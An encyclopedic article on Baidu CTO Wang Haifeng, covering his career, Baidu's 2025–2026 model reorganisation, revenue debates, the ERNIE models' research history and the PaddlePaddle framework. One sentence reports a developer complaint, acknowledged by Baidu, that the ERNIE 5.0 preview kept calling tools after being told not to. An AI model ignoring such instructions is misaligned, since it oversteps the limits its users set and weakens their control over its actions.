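# Wang Haifeng, chief technology officer of Baidu

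## Wang's career and the posts held at Baidu

Wang Haifeng is a Chinese computer scientist who has been chief technology officer of Baidu since May 2019. His field is natural language processing, which deals with human language. At Baidu, he led the teams behind ERNIE, the company's family of language and multimodal models, and PaddlePaddle, its deep learning framework. Baidu was founded in 2000 and runs a search engine that has earned its money from advertising for most of the company's history. It also rents out computing power, operates robotaxis and builds AI models. Its chief executive is Robin Li (Li Yanhong), a co-founder.

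A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and estimates which words are likely to come next or to fill a gap. Current language models are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers. Most of the adjusting happens in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts parts of its data, and after each error an algorithm shifts the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. A deep learning framework is software that engineers use to define, train and run these networks without having to write the underlying mathematics and chip instructions afresh each time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. It usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but people disagree about the exact threshold.

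### From machine translation to chief technology officer

Wang spent ten years at the Harbin Institute of Technology, in north-east China, earning a bachelor's degree, a master's and, in 1999, a doctorate, all in computer science. Harbin Institute of Technology's *王海峰* (2024), a biography page that covers events up to about 2013, lists three employers after that. Wang was an associate researcher at Microsoft Research China from March 1999 to June 2000 and a research scientist at iSilk.com until February 2002. Wang then spent almost eight years at Toshiba's research centre in China, where he became chief research scientist and deputy director and ran the research division.

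Many of Wang's papers from the Toshiba years are about machine translation. Statistical translation systems of that period learned from sentences paired with their translations, and very few such pairs existed for many combinations of languages. Wang and Wu Hua, a frequent co-author, worked on ways round the shortage. In a 2007 paper, they used a pivot approach, in which a system translates between two languages that share few texts by going through a third that shares plenty with both. In another paper from the same year, Wang, Wu and a colleague used an older translation program, built on hand-written rules, to produce paired sentences for a statistical one.

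Wang's job at Toshiba ended in January 2010, and he joined Baidu that year. Ye and Teng (2019) report in *Baidu Names New Tech Chief After Nine Years Without CTO* that Baidu's chief technology officer, Li Yinan, also resigned that January, days after the chief operating officer left. Baidu then had no chief technology officer until it gave Wang the title.

*李彦宏坐镇，年轻人冲锋，老将离场*, by 王 (2026) of the Chinese business outlet EqualOcean, gives the fullest account of what Wang controlled in those nine years, post by post. At various times Wang was in charge of products (search, the news feed, the mobile app) and of the technology underneath them, including natural language processing, data and security. *Haifeng Wang*, Baidu's official biography, supplies several of the dates. Wang became a vice president in 2013 and, according to EqualOcean, helped set up the Institute of Deep Learning, Baidu's laboratory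 for research on neural networks, the same year. Wang also continued to research translation, and the Harbin list has papers by Wang on statistical translation from 2011 and 2012.

From 2014 to 2017 Wang oversaw the core search products, the job closest to the business that paid for the research. Wang returned to technology in 2017 and put together the AI Technology Platform Group, known inside the company as AIG. In 2018 one of the group's executive directors was responsible for natural language processing, knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as links between things) and PaddlePaddle. Baidu promoted Wang to senior vice president that year, and at the end of it Wang also took on the Technology Group, which looked after the company's basic technology.

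The promotion of 31 May 2019 filled the vacancy but changed Wang's job less than the new title suggests. Wang had run both groups for about half a year and, Ye and Teng report, continued to direct them. The timing may be significant, because Baidu had just reported a first-quarter loss of RMB 327 million, its first quarterly loss since it listed in 2005, and the head of its search company, Xiang Hailong, left that same month. Wang has also been dean of Baidu Research and directs a state-approved centre for deep learning that Baidu leads.

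Wang was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main international society for the field, in 2013. The year comes from a weak source, The Org's staff directory page *Haifeng Wang*, but it fits the Harbin biography, which lists the presidency as a current post and gives no date later than 2013. EqualOcean's 王 describes Wang as the first ACL president of Chinese descent. Wang is also a fellow of the ACL and of the IEEE, the engineers' association, and was the founding chair of the ACL's Asia-Pacific chapter. The EqualOcean article also lists a Chinese State Technological Invention Award, without a year, and says that Wang has been a candidate three times in elections to the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

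### The reorganisation of 2025 and 2026

Wang led the development of ERNIE Bot, the chatbot Baidu released in 2023. This work remained under him until 25 November 2025, when the company announced two new departments for large models, both reporting to Li. According to Pandaily's *Baidu Establishes Two New Large Model R&D Departments Reporting Directly to CEO* (2025), the foundation model department, under Wu Tian, was to build general-purpose models. The applied model department, under Jia Lei, was to tune models and explore specialised ones for particular lines of business. Wang stayed on as chief technology officer, chair of the technical strategy committee and dean of Baidu Research.

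Pandaily describes the foundation model department's task in English as "general-purpose AI models". The technology site 快科技's *入职20年 百度集团副总裁吴甜离职 97后接棒* (2026) uses *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for AGI. The Chinese phrase can mean either general-purpose AI or AGI, so the two versions give different impressions of how ambitious the department was meant to be.

Both new heads came from within Baidu. Wu had joined the company in 2006 and moved into its newly formed natural language processing department in 2010. She was the AIG executive director whose 2018 remit is described above, and from 2020 she was also deputy director of the deep learning centre that Wang directs. Jia was Baidu's chief architect for speech technology. The reporting line changed in November 2025, but the general models went to Wu, who had worked in Wang's organisation for years.

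That stopped being true in 2026. In May, Baidu set up a model committee above the two departments, which also reports to Li. Wu stopped heading the foundation model department the same month, according to the National Business Daily reporter 可 (2026), in *百度集团副总裁吴甜，已离职*. She then became deputy dean of Baidu Research, which put her back under Wang, its head. 财经网's *百度持续加码AI技术投入* (2026), a company publicity text of 1 July, announced that Sun Tianxiang had joined Baidu to run the foundation model department and sit on the model committee. Sun, born in 1997, has a doctorate from Fudan University in Shanghai and worked on MOSS, an early Chinese chatbot, before founding a start-up. According to EqualOcean, Sun replaced Wu directly in July, but if she stepped down in May, someone else headed the department for some weeks, and none of these reports names that person.

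Rumours spread on 29 October 2026 that Wu had left the company altogether. A Baidu public relations manager confirmed them in a social media post the same day and said the company's technical work was still moving forward. Wu had worked at Baidu for twenty years. Another of the model leaders, He Jingzhou, had by then moved from the foundation model department to the group that runs the Baidu app.

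Sun's appointment is arguably the bigger change for Wang. After November 2025 Wang had no formal authority over the models, but could still expect considerable informal influence over a department run by a long-standing colleague. Sun does not have that tie to Wang. How much say Wang has through the technical strategy committee is hard to judge from outside, and the reports that name Sun as a member of the model committee do not list its other members.

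Li gave reasons for the change on Baidu's earnings call of 26 February 2026, which StatementDog's *百度 (BIDU) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* transcribes. One team would keep developing the general model. The other would work closely with the business units to cut cost and response time, and could use other companies' models where those did the job better, since Li believed no single model can lead everywhere. The change also reflected a belief that "applications matter more than models because models ultimately create value through applications". Li did not explain why both teams should report to the chief executive when the company has a chief technology officer. Wang was not on the call, where Baidu was represented by Li, the heads of the mobile and cloud groups and the chief financial officer.

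The EqualOcean article of 18 August 2026 is the most recent dated account that lists Wang as holding the three posts.

### The dispute over technology and revenue

EqualOcean's 王 interprets the sequence as a judgment that Wang could handle the technical side of the job but was somewhat less capable of delivering commercial results. In 王's view, this displeased Li because the money and staff committed had not produced the revenue.

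This is a journalist's interpretation. The article doesn't quote Li or anyone else at Baidu expressing dissatisfaction with Wang. It cites an unnamed industry source close to the company who thought Baidu had concentrated too much on technology and been slow to turn it into business, but the source was criticizing Baidu rather than any one executive. The other evidence is comparative. Press reports in July 2026 put the annual recurring revenue of ByteDance's model business at $4 billion, more than the other main Chinese model companies combined. Baidu's market value, meanwhile, had fallen from over $120 billion at its 2021 peak to about $35 billion.

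Baidu reports revenue for its "core AI-powered business", which covers cloud infrastructure, AI applications, robotaxis and what it calls AI-native marketing (advertising through chat agents and digital presenters). The figures come from unaudited management accounts. Baidu (2026) reports RMB 40.0 billion for 2025, up 48%. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Baidu Highlights Massive AI Growth in Latest Financial Report* (2026) gives RMB 26.1 billion, up 36%. The quarterly figures in the table are from Baidu (2026) for the first two quarters and from 凤凰网科技's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026) for the third. "General business" is Baidu without its video service, iQIYI.

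| Period | AI-powered revenue (RMB billion) | Share of general business | Total revenue (RMB billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27.0 | 26% | 133.1 |
| 2025 | 40.0 | 39% | 129.1 |
| First quarter 2026 | 13.6 | 52% | 32.1 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 12.5 | 50% | 31.3 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 13.2 | 53% | 30.8 |

The second column shows that AI did bring in money. Total revenue fell because the old advertising business shrank faster than AI could grow. 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026) reports that online marketing revenue fell 22% from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026, to RMB 11.9 billion, and that the Baidu app lost about 104 million monthly users over the same twelve months. Li said of those results that the AI-first strategy was paying off despite the pressure on advertising. The EqualOcean article's verdict on Wang is hard to reconcile with its own later passage, which calls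 AI the company's growth engine and blames the decline on traditional advertising.

But the totals are not a defense of Wang either, because they show very little about what ERNIE earns. AI revenue grew by RMB 13 billion in 2025. AI-native marketing accounted for RMB 7.4 billion of that, and some of it may simply be old advertising customers buying a newer kind of advertisement. In 2026 the growth came from cloud infrastructure, where revenue rose from RMB 4.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to RMB 8.2 billion a year later. That is more than the whole increase in AI revenue. The fastest-growing part of cloud infrastructure was the rental of AI chips, which customers can use without using ERNIE. Revenue from AI applications, the first place to look for the commercial value of a good model, grew 5% in 2025 and was roughly flat in the third quarter of 2026. However, 凤凰网科技 reports that outside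 customers' payments for running models on Baidu's Qianfan platform grew more than twelvefold in a year. Without the amount in yuan, that could be a large business or a very small one.

The accounts give some support to the charge that Baidu's models have not yet sold well as products, but Wang is not necessarily responsible. Since 2017 Wang has held technology posts, while other executives have run the units that sell the products. Shen Dou heads the cloud group. The ERNIE app belongs to the mobile group, which also has search and advertising and, by EqualOcean's count, has had four heads since 2019. Still, a product built on a weak model can fail however well it is sold, and revenue figures cannot separate the effects of a weak model from those of poor selling.

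Other executives' positions also changed. About fourteen people at vice-president level left Baidu in the two years or so after 2023. In January 2026, Baidu moved its document and online storage services out of the mobile group into a new unit under a vice president, Wang Ying, who reports directly to Li. Li is shortening the reporting lines in products as well as in models, so he may have had no particular complaint about Wang Haifeng.

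## The ERNIE models and Wang's part in them

Baidu's research papers and outside tests are better evidence than its revenue of how good the ERNIE models are and how much Wang contributed to them. Revenue is a poor measure of the models' quality and does not show his contribution at all. The first paper, from April 2019, describes a small Chinese-language model and does not list Wang as an author. Baidu made him chief technology officer a month later.

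### The research models, 2019 to 2021

ERNIE stands for "Enhanced Representation through Knowledge Integration". Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE*, started from BERT, a model Google had published the year before. (This Wang is Wang Shuohuan, also of Baidu. Zhang and colleagues published a separate model called ERNIE in the same year.) BERT learned by predicting randomly hidden words in a text from the remaining words.

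The paper's example sentence begins "Harry Potter is a series of fantasy novels" and ends with the name of the author, J. K. Rowling. If the program hides only "Harry", the model can guess it from "Potter" without having learned anything about the books. ERNIE's training therefore had three stages. In the first, the program hid single words, or single characters in Chinese, much as BERT's did. In the second it hid whole phrases, such as "a series of", and in the third it hid whole names. When all of "J. K. Rowling" is hidden, the model can't use the initials to guess the surname, and the best clue left is the fact that Rowling wrote Harry Potter.

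The model had to learn facts from its training text, because the team did not feed them in directly. That text came from Chinese Wikipedia and Baidu's own encyclopedia, news pages and discussion forum. Ordinary language software marked where phrases and names began and ended.

The team trained three versions of the model on a tenth of the data to measure the effect of hiding phrases and names as well as single characters. It tested them on the Chinese part of XNLI, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The version trained by hiding only single characters got 76.8% of answers right. Hiding phrases as well raised this to 77.3%, and adding names raised it to 77.6%. The full model, trained on all the data, reached 78.4%, compared with 77.2% for BERT.

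Sun and colleagues credit ERNIE's lead over BERT to the masking, but in their results other changes appear to have helped too. Masking phrases and names raised the score by 0.8 points, and so did training on all of the data instead of a tenth of it. In another comparison, the team added forum conversations to the text and trained the model to tell real exchanges from ones with a random sentence swapped in, which raised the score by 1.0 point. In one of the paper's six fill-in-the-name examples, ERNIE correctly gave Einstein as the founder of relativity, while BERT produced a string that isn't a word. In another, ERNIE wrongly gave Melbourne as the capital of Australia.

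Three months later, *ERNIE 2.0* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) made gap-filling one of seven training tasks. Others included putting shuffled passages back in order and judging whether two sentences came from the same document. Another used a search engine's logs to train the model to predict, from a query and a page title, whether users had clicked on that title. A network that learns tasks one after another tends to get worse at the earlier ones. To avoid this, ERNIE 2.0 started from what it had already learned each time a task was added, and trained on the new task together with all the old ones. According to the paper's summary, ERNIE 2.0 outperformed BERT and XLNet, another leading model of the time, on 16 tasks, but in the paper's results table XLNet scores higher on one of them, by 89.8 to 89.1.

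By July 2021 the model had grown to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It also learned from a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as a triple made up of two things and the relation between them. In *ERNIE 3.0*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) paired each triple with an encyclopedia sentence that mentioned both things, then hid either the relation or some words of the sentence. The model could use the sentence to recover the relation, or the triple to recover the words. The graph supplied only 0.7 billion of the roughly 540 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, before the team gave some sources extra weight. An English version scored 90.6% on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding on which people score 89.8%.

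That December, Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory scaled the same design up to 260 billion parameters. In *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) also tried to make the output more credible and easier to control. For control, they labelled the training texts by genre, topic, keywords, sentiment and length, so that a user could ask for any combination. For credibility, they trained the model to tell original text from text that ERNIE 3.0 had generated. Titan could then write several drafts and pick the one that looked most like original text. This check is weaker than the word "credible" suggests, because a falsehood that reads like good human prose would pass.

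Newer language models, including later versions of ERNIE, have replaced these models and dropped most of their special training exercises. The newer models learn mainly by predicting what comes next in very large amounts of data.

### ERNIE Bot, ERNIE 4.5 and ERNIE 5.0

Baidu released ERNIE Bot in March 2023, ahead of its Chinese rivals. 王 writes that ERNIE Bot led the domestic field for a time, before ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent overtook it. Two years later Baidu launched ERNIE 4.5 and X1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Fortune (2025) described the launch as an apparent attempt to regain momentum against DeepSeek. Baidu released an update, X1.1, in September 2025.

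On 30 June 2025 Baidu published the weights of ERNIE 4.5, the trained numbers that let other people run the model on their own machines. Robin Li had repeatedly called open-source AI a "wealth trap", according to ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). Publishing the weights made independent testing easier. The 300-billion-parameter version scored 15 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, below the median of 22 for open models of similar size and type, according to Dataconomy's *ERNIE 4.5 300B A47B*.

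ERNIE 5.0 was a much more ambitious model. Artificial Analysis' *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview* dates the preview to 13 November 2025, twelve days before the model teams moved from Wang to Li. So the teams developed ERNIE 5.0 largely under Wang, although Baidu didn't publish the technical report until 4 February 2026.

In *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report*, Baidu's ERNIE team (2026) describes training one network from scratch on text, images, audio and video together, so that it can take in and produce all four. Many other systems handle pictures and sound by attaching extra parts to a finished language model. ERNIE 5.0 turns everything into tokens in a single sequence and always predicts the next group of tokens. For text, it predicts the next word or piece of a word. For an image, it predicts a coarse version first and then finer ones, with all the tokens at each level of detail predicted at once.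 It treats a video as a series of images. For sound, the first token at each moment carries the meaning, and later ones add voice and tone.

The description "one model from scratch" needs some qualification, because a separately trained network sharpens the main model's low-resolution pictures. The part that turns sound into tokens was also trained partly to imitate Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model.

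ERNIE 5.0 is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token. Earlier ERNIE models kept separate experts for separate media. ERNIE 5.0 has one shared pool, and the router receives no label indicating whether a token comes from a sentence or a photograph. The experts still specialised, with some active across all four media and others mostly in one. The experts most active in understanding images overlapped little with those most active in generating them.

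ERNIE 5.0 uses fewer than 3% of its parameters for any one token. The technical report describes it only as a trillion-parameter model, but *Baidu's Multimodal Bids*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives a total of 2.4 trillion, which means fewer than 72 billion are active per token. This reduces the arithmetic, though the machines that run the model still have to store all 2.4 trillion parameters. Titan had about a ninth as many parameters but used all 260 billion for every token, so it needed at least three and a half times as much arithmetic per token as ERNIE 5.0. In 2021 Sun and colleagues chose not to use a mixture-of-experts design for Titan because, as far as they knew, none had yet outperformed a model that used all its parameters.

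The other new method is elastic training. A company usually wants a model in several sizes, and the standard method is to train a large one and then compress it separately for each size. The ERNIE team trained the sizes together. For about a quarter of the training examples, the program skipped some of the layers. For about a fifth, it restricted the router to a random subset of the experts, and for another fifth it had the router pick fewer experts per token. This trained parts of the network to work without the rest, so engineers could later cut a smaller model out of the large one.

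The ERNIE team tested this on an experimental version of ERNIE 5.0. The smaller model had 35.8% of the full model's parameters and used 53.7% as many per token. It averaged 75.17 on seven benchmarks, against 75.55 for the full model. The smaller model went through its own later stages of training after the cut, so its score doesn't show how well it worked straight away. It scored about two points lower than the full model on a coding test and a test of tool use, and a point higher on a test of questions about images. A simpler cut, in which the router picked a quarter of the usual number of experts, lowered scores by about one point on average and made text generation more than 15% faster.

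By the team's own figures, ERNIE 5.0 is ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on factual questions (74.0 to 69.3 on SimpleQA) but well behind it on hard mathematics (79.6 to 93.3 on HMMT 2025) and programming (76.2 to 86.3 on LiveCodeBench). The team acknowledges in its report a "moderate gap" on the hardest reasoning tests. The report also says ERNIE 5.0 matches or beats OpenAI's GPT-5 on most of the reasoning, mathematics and coding tests, but the accompanying table doesn't support this, as ERNIE is ahead on only three of the ten. Google and OpenAI have since released successors to both models.

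Outside opinion of the model improved over the winter. The Batch wrote that the November preview fell short of expectations, and mentioned a developer's complaint, which Baidu acknowledged, that the model kept calling tools after being told not to. In January 2026 a newer version ranked eighth on the text leaderboard of LMArena, where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. The news site The Decoder reported that this made it the highest-ranked Chinese model, and that it was second in the world in mathematics.

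### Whether Wang was ERNIE's architect

"Architect" can mean the person who designed something or the person in charge of building it. The author lists help distinguish the two.

| Publication | Date | People named | Listed first | Wang Haifeng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ERNIE* | April 2019 | 10 | Sun Yu | not listed |
| *ERNIE 2.0* | July 2019 | 7 | Sun Yu | last |
| *ERNIE 3.0* | July 2021 | 22 | Sun Yu | last |
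| *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* | December 2021 | 29 | Sun Yu | last |
| *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* | February 2026 | several hundred | Wang Haifeng | first |

In this field, the last place in an author list usually goes to the senior researcher who runs the group, and the first to whoever did most of the work. Wang's move from last to first in 2026 probably doesn't mean his role changed. The contributors section of the ERNIE 5.0 report lists names without tasks. The names are alphabetical after the first few dozen, but those at the top appear to be in order of rank, starting with Wang, then Wu Hua, then Wu Tian, who was a vice president.

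So the author lists don't support calling Wang the "architect" of ERNIE in the sense of its designer. The idea that gave ERNIE its name came from a paper that doesn't list Wang as an author, and none of the later papers connects a particular method with Wang. Judging by authorship, Sun Yu and Wu Hua have better claims. Sun was first author four times and is fourth on the ERNIE 5.0 list. Wu, Wang's co-author from the Toshiba years, is the only person near the top of that list, besides Sun, who also co-wrote all four earlier papers. But author lists are a crude record, and Wang, who had worked on language for two decades by 2019, may well have shaped choices that no paper attributes to anyone.

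The evidence that Wang directed the work is much stronger. The models drew on language research, knowledge graphs and search logs, and Baidu trained them on PaddlePaddle. By the time of the first two papers, Wang had run the groups or products behind all four, and having one executive who knew them all presumably helped. Wang also led the work on ERNIE Bot. More than two months after Baidu took the model teams away from Wang, it still put Wang at the head of the ERNIE 5.0 contributors.

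### The models since November 2025

Baidu released ERNIE 5.1 and the ERNIE 5.5 Flash models after the teams had left Wang's line of command. ERNIE 5.1, released in May 2026, still owes a great deal to the earlier period, because Baidu extracted it from ERNIE 5.0 by the elastic method. CnTechPost's *Baidu releases Ernie 5.1* (2026) reports that it has a third of ERNIE 5.0's parameters and about half as many active per token. If ERNIE 5.0 has 2.4 trillion parameters, ERNIE 5.1 has about 800 billion, with at most 36 billion active.

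Baidu said pre-training cost 6% of what it does for comparable models. The figure is that low only because the company had already paid to train ERNIE 5.0, and it would be higher if it included a share of that expense.

A preview of ERNIE 5.1 came 13th on LMArena's text leaderboard with 1,476 points, according to The Decoder. ERNIE 5.0 had been eighth in January with 1,460 points, so Baidu had improved its model, but others had improved theirs faster. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 1,503 points, only 27 more than ERNIE 5.1, and a lead of that size means winning about 54 of every 100 comparisons. CnTechPost reports a fourth place worldwide in an LMArena evaluation, which may refer to a different leaderboard, as LMArena has several.

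ERNIE 5.5 Flash is more clearly separate from Wang's work. Baidu trained it from scratch, without weights from the models built under Wang, and released it four months after Sun Tianxiang took over the foundation model department, though some of the design work may predate Sun's appointment. The model has 280 billion parameters, of which 14 billion (5%) are active per token. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) reports 33.5 trillion tokens of training data and describes changes to the experts and the handling of long texts.

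Each layer after the first chooses ten of 512 experts for each token and also uses one that is always on. Baidu's engineers had found that a single router's scores are a poor guide to which experts would help most. An expert that the router passes over also gets no feedback from that token, so bad choices tend to repeat. In ERNIE 5.5, several routers score the experts jointly, so one router's mistake has less effect. For long texts, only one layer in seven keeps every earlier token individually available. The rest compress each block of 128 tokens into a single entry and keep only the most recent tokens in full. This makes it practical to work with up to a million tokens at once.

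Baidu published the base model, which had only been pre-trained, on 5 November 2026. TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) reports that paying developers could use the Preview, the first version with further training, from 11 November. The further training was for coding, agent work (multi-step tasks carried out with tools) and office tasks. Baidu released the Preview's weights on 24 November under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026).

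There are few independent scores for the recent models. Dataconomy's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview* lists a score of 29 for the preview of ERNIE 5.0 on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index. The preview has no score on the current version because it has no public API through which outside programs could use it, according to Artificial Analysis' *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Previewの知能、性能、料金の分析*. The tests in the index have changed, so the 29 can't be compared with the 58 points that put Claude Opus 5.5 first on the new version at its launch, or with the 46 of China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, both reported by Artificial Analysis (2026) in October. ERNIE 5.5 came out nine days after that launch. Its weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware can now test it.

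ERNIE has lost more ground with users than on the leaderboards. 王 reproduces the research company QuestMobile's ranking of AI apps in China by monthly users in June 2026. ByteDance's Doubao came first with 382 million, followed by Alibaba's Qianwen with 167 million and DeepSeek with 130 million. The ERNIE app was not in the top ten, so it presumably had fewer users than the tenth-placed app, which had 6.2 million. The ranking covers only stand-alone apps, but Baidu also uses AI in its search engine, and Li said in November 2025 that AI generated the great majority of search results. ERNIE may therefore reach many more people than use its app, although they came to Baidu to search and did not choose ERNIE over Doubao.

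## PaddlePaddle and the national deep learning laboratory

Baidu trains the ERNIE models on PaddlePaddle, its own deep learning framework. Few companies maintain their own, and most AI developers use PyTorch, a free framework that began at Meta. PaddlePaddle is also free, and Baidu has spent ten years trying to get others to build on it. Wang has led it for much of that time. He also directs a national deep learning laboratory whose work is hard to distinguish from Baidu's.

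### What the framework does

Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently set to 3, and should turn the input 2 into the answer 10. It multiplies the two numbers and gets 6, which is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16. PaddlePaddle records the multiplication, subtraction and squaring, then works backwards through the record, using the chain rule of calculus, to get the gradient, the rate at which the error changes as the parameter changes. Here the gradient is −16, so raising the parameter slightly will reduce the error. A step up to 3.16 changes the answer to 6.32 and cuts the squared error to about 13.5. ERNIE 5.0 went through the same cycle with more than a trillion parameters.

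At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, which fills 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Training needs far more memory, because the chips also have to hold the gradients, the intermediate results and the running averages that the training algorithm uses to set the size of its steps. Baidu's *ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B Pre-Training*, a guide for engineers, gives 96 such chips as the minimum for training a model with 300 billion parameters, although its weights would fit on eight. Running a finished model takes much less memory. Baidu's *ERNIE-4.5-VL-424B-A47B-Base-PT* (2025) gives a set-up with 16 chips for a version with 424 billion parameters, whose weights need 11.

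The framework therefore has to split a large model across many chips and coordinate their work. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* describes several methods of splitting used together. The team divided the layers among 12 groups of chips, with each group passing its results to the next. It also cut the large tables of numbers inside the layers into four parts and spread the experts over 64 chips. Copies of this arrangement worked on different training examples and combined their gradients.

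Chips still sometimes ran out of memory, especially early in training, when the router sent too many tokens to the same experts. The team changed the software so that a chip that ran out of memory moved some of its intermediate results elsewhere and kept running.

### Xu Wei's project and Wang's

PaddlePaddle began as an internal tool, and Baidu opened it to the public in 2016. On 1 September of that year, Baidu (2016) announced in a press release that an early version was already on the code-sharing site GitHub and that the full release would follow on 30 September. A profile of Xu Wei on IT World Canada also dates the opening to late 2016, though some accounts give 2017.

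Xu, who held the title of distinguished scientist, led the development. According to the profile, the work had taken more than three years, so it probably started around 2013. By the time of the release, Baidu's engineers were using PaddlePaddle for advertising, search ranking, image classification and machine translation. Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, presented it as a tool for ordinary programmers. He said other frameworks were harder to use because they gave researchers so much flexibility.

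Xu's team, not Wang, built PaddlePaddle. In 2016 Wang was running the core search products, which made him one of its bigger users inside the company. By 2018 PaddlePaddle belonged to his AI Technology Platform Group. He turned it from an internal tool into a platform for outside developers, and later into one that could train very large models.

Baidu has used the name "PaddlePaddle 3.0" for two different products. The first, dated July 2018 in a timeline in Baidu's conference slides *Recent Advances of PaddlePaddle*, was a package of tools for building and managing models. Baidu released the current 3.0 on 1 April 2025, and by May 2026 it had reached version 3.3.1.

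### The current version

Splitting a model by hand takes a lot of code, much of it for moving numbers between chips. *End-to-end Adaptive Distributed Training on PaddlePaddle* (2021) described a Baidu system meant to adjust the split to the model and the available machines, even if those machines changed during training. In version 3, the developer marks how to divide a few of the tables and the framework derives the rest, as Baidu Geek Talk's *How PaddlePaddle 3.0 Simplifies Large‑Model Distributed Training with Automatic Parallelism* explains. If a developer splits the columns of a table across four chips, for example, each chip produces a quarter of the output, and the framework adds the instruction to gather the whole output when the next step needs it. In an article republished by BestHub, Baidu's engineers say this removes 80% of the code for distributing the training of Llama, Meta's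 language model.

PaddlePaddle's introduction to version 3.2 goes further, saying that the software finds the most efficient way to split a model. But the ERNIE 5.0 team says it developed its own strategy for splitting its model. Experts apparently still make the main choices for the largest models.

Version 3 also has a compiler that merges small operations. If a chip has to multiply two tables and then add a third, it would normally write the product to memory and read it back before adding. The compiler combines the two steps into one operation, so the chip can skip that write and read. Baidu Tech Salon's *PaddlePaddle Framework 3.0 Released* reports that some operations run up to four times as fast, and that training as a whole is 27.4% faster. The overall speedup matters more to a company paying for computing time. It is much smaller, presumably because most training time goes to large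 multiplications that engineers had already tuned.

According to the same article, PaddlePaddle supports more than 60 series of chips. This is important in China because US export controls have limited the supply of Nvidia's best chips. Version 3.1 of PaddlePaddle made it easier to add support for chips whose software resembles Nvidia's. Baidu's tools for further training of ERNIE models work on chips from Nvidia, Huawei's Ascend line and Kunlunxin, Baidu's own chip business. But Baidu didn't necessarily train its main models on all the chips it supports. The pre-training guide for the 300-billion-parameter ERNIE 4.5 specifies Nvidia's H800.

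Baidu reports that pre-training its largest ERNIE 4.5 language model reached 47% "model FLOPs utilisation", meaning that the model's own calculations used 47% of the arithmetic the chips could theoretically have done. Chips lose the rest mainly while waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The figure depends on the model and the network between the machines as well as on the framework, so it doesn't show how PaddlePaddle compares with PyTorch. BestHub's *How Baidu’s Wenxin Model and PaddlePaddle Accelerate AI in the Intelligent Era*, a report on a talk by Wang, gives a training efficiency of 98.8% for an earlier ERNIE model. That must be a different measure, probably the share of the week the machines spent training rather than stopped by a fault.

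The best-documented piece of engineering is FlashMask. Baidu developed it for attention, the step in which a model computes how much each token should draw on the others. A mask marks the pairs of tokens to leave out. In text, a token may draw only on the tokens before it, while the parts of an image may all draw on one another. Baidu trained ERNIE 5.0 on sequences that mixed text and images, so the masks were irregular and varied between examples.

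A full mask for 131,072 tokens has about 17 billion entries. The entries to leave out tend to lie in unbroken stretches. *FlashBias* (2025) describes FlashMask as recording only where each stretch starts and ends. This takes four numbers per token, or about half a million in all.

The ERNIE team reports that FlashMask ran up to 200% faster than FlexAttention, PyTorch's tool for the same job, and made training as a whole more than 20% faster. That advantage over FlexAttention may not have lasted. *FlashMask-3* (2026) tests a successor that beat the original FlashMask by 82.6% on average but FlexAttention by only 55.3%, so FlexAttention must have been faster than the original in at least some of those tests. FlashMask also can't handle every mask. *CompileMask* (2026), which proposes a rival method, found that four of the seven kinds it tested were too complex for FlashMask's four numbers per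 token.

### How many people use it

Wang announced on 9 September 2025 that the "PaddlePaddle ERNIE ecosystem" had more than 23.33 million developers and 760,000 enterprises, according to Deep News' *Baidu CTO Wang Haifeng* (2025). Baidu does not appear to have published a newer count.

The total has risen quickly. BestHub's *WAIC 2022* gives 4.77 million developers and 180,000 enterprises for May 2022, and Pandaily's *Baidu’s CTO Wang Haifeng* (2023) gives 7.5 million developers for July 2023. The number of developers then roughly tripled in the 26 months before Wang's announcement. However, the two earlier figures were for PaddlePaddle, and the 2025 figure also covers ERNIE. It probably includes programmers who pay to use an ERNIE model over the internet and may never use PaddlePaddle.

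It is also unclear what someone has to do to count as a developer. Totals of this kind usually include everyone who has ever registered, so a student who took one online course in 2021 would count the same as an engineer who trains models every day. A much stricter measure is the number of forks on GitHub, which are copies people make to change the code or build on it. PaddlePaddle's page showed about 5,900 forks some time after version 3.1. This measure is too strict, since most people who use a framework never need to copy its source code, but 5,900 is still far below 23 million.

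Wang's figures don't allow a proper comparison with PyTorch, because they include neither the number of active users of each platform nor the share of new models built with each. Baidu did claim first place in China's market for deep learning platforms in 2022. The other evidence is indirect and points towards PyTorch. Baidu publishes ERNIE 4.5 in two formats, one for PaddlePaddle and one for PyTorch, according to its *ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B-PT*. The 16-chip set-up for the 424-billion-parameter model uses the PyTorch format and vLLM, a program from outside Baidu. PaddlePaddle's developers also added a way in version 3.2.2 to load models in the format of Hugging Face, the American site where most open models appear. Baidu would have had much less reason to do any of this if most of the people it wanted to reach already used PaddlePaddle.

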